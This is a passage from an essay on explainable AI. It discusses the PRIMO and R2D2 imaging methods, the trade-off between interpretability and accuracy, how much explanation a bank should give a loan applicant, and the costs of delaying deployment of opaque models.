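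A method called PRIMO shows how such a problem can spread. It learns from 30,720 snapshots of simulated black holes and uses them to fill the gaps in the telescope's data, which made the image of M87* about twice as sharp. PRIMO doesn't use a deep neural network, and its algorithm is fairly transparent. But its finest details come from the simulations, and no independent method can check details smaller than the telescope can resolve. The paper therefore advises against relying on those details. This is less of a concern for M87*, where a clear group of simulations fits the observations, than it would be for Sagittarius A*.

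An astronomer who wants to judge PRIMO should ask about its training data before its algorithm, which is the kind of targeted question that Creel recommends. The paper's own conditions also support starting with the data, because nobody can tell whether training data are varied enough, or track a bias, without knowing what the data are and which choices the developers made. The astronomers can do without a system-level explanation of a trained network only because they have a good deal of partial transparency about everything around it.

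*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* also gives a reason to be cautious about applying its conclusion to Ana's bank. A biased picture of a black hole is unlikely to harm anyone. For tools like COMPAS, the paper finds good reasons to prefer interpretable models, because opacity makes it hard to tell whether a decision is fair and because the person affected may have a right to know the reasons for it.

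### What better explanations cost

An interpretable model takes experts time because they must build their knowledge of the subject into it. But some designs add transparency with little extra work. R2D2, an imaging method for radio astronomy, uses a series of neural networks, each of which refines the image from the one before. Its designers wanted speed on large datasets, but astronomers can also inspect the image after every stage. Although each network remains a black box, this should make a serious mistake by one of them easier to locate.

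Lost accuracy is harder to estimate in general. The physicists Guest, Cranmer and Whiteson, who reviewed deep learning at the Large Hadron Collider, expect some trade-off between performance and interpretability. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites a study by Dold and Fahrion against this view. Their interpretable models produced catalogs of star clusters about as good as existing ones. But the existing catalogs came from conventional modeling, not from black boxes, so the study provides little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model over a black box. For tabular data like Ana's application, Rudin's examples suggest that the loss is often small or zero. For images and language it is probably larger.

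Explanations can also make people trust a model more without helping them judge it better, as several of the experiments with laypeople found. The bank could limit this risk by giving its auditors all the information about the model, and giving Ana only the main reasons for its decision and a page where she can try out changes.

Even a good explanation takes up attention. A credit officer who spends two minutes on an explanation for each of 40 applications loses 80 minutes a day. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) treat judgment as a resource that can run out, and argue that training people's judgment can make up for some opacity. In one of their examples, a system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewer sees from the video that there is no weapon, without needing to know why the system made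 the mistake. But Wood and Rebera also expect users to have some minimum knowledge of how a system works, and a credit officer often has no evidence as decisive as the video.

The greatest harm comes when people refuse to use a model until they can explain it. In 2018 a committee of the UK House of Lords recommended this for AI systems that could substantially affect someone's life, and accepted that it might delay the use of deep neural networks. Zerilli and colleagues object that such a rule could keep the best methods out of the fields that would gain most from them. The harm from delay depends on the alternative. A bank loses almost nothing by waiting if it has a scorecard that predicts about as well as its network. But if a hospital has a network that finds tumors its doctors miss, waiting would harm patients. The hospital would do better to use the network under close checks while its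 researchers keep trying to explain it.
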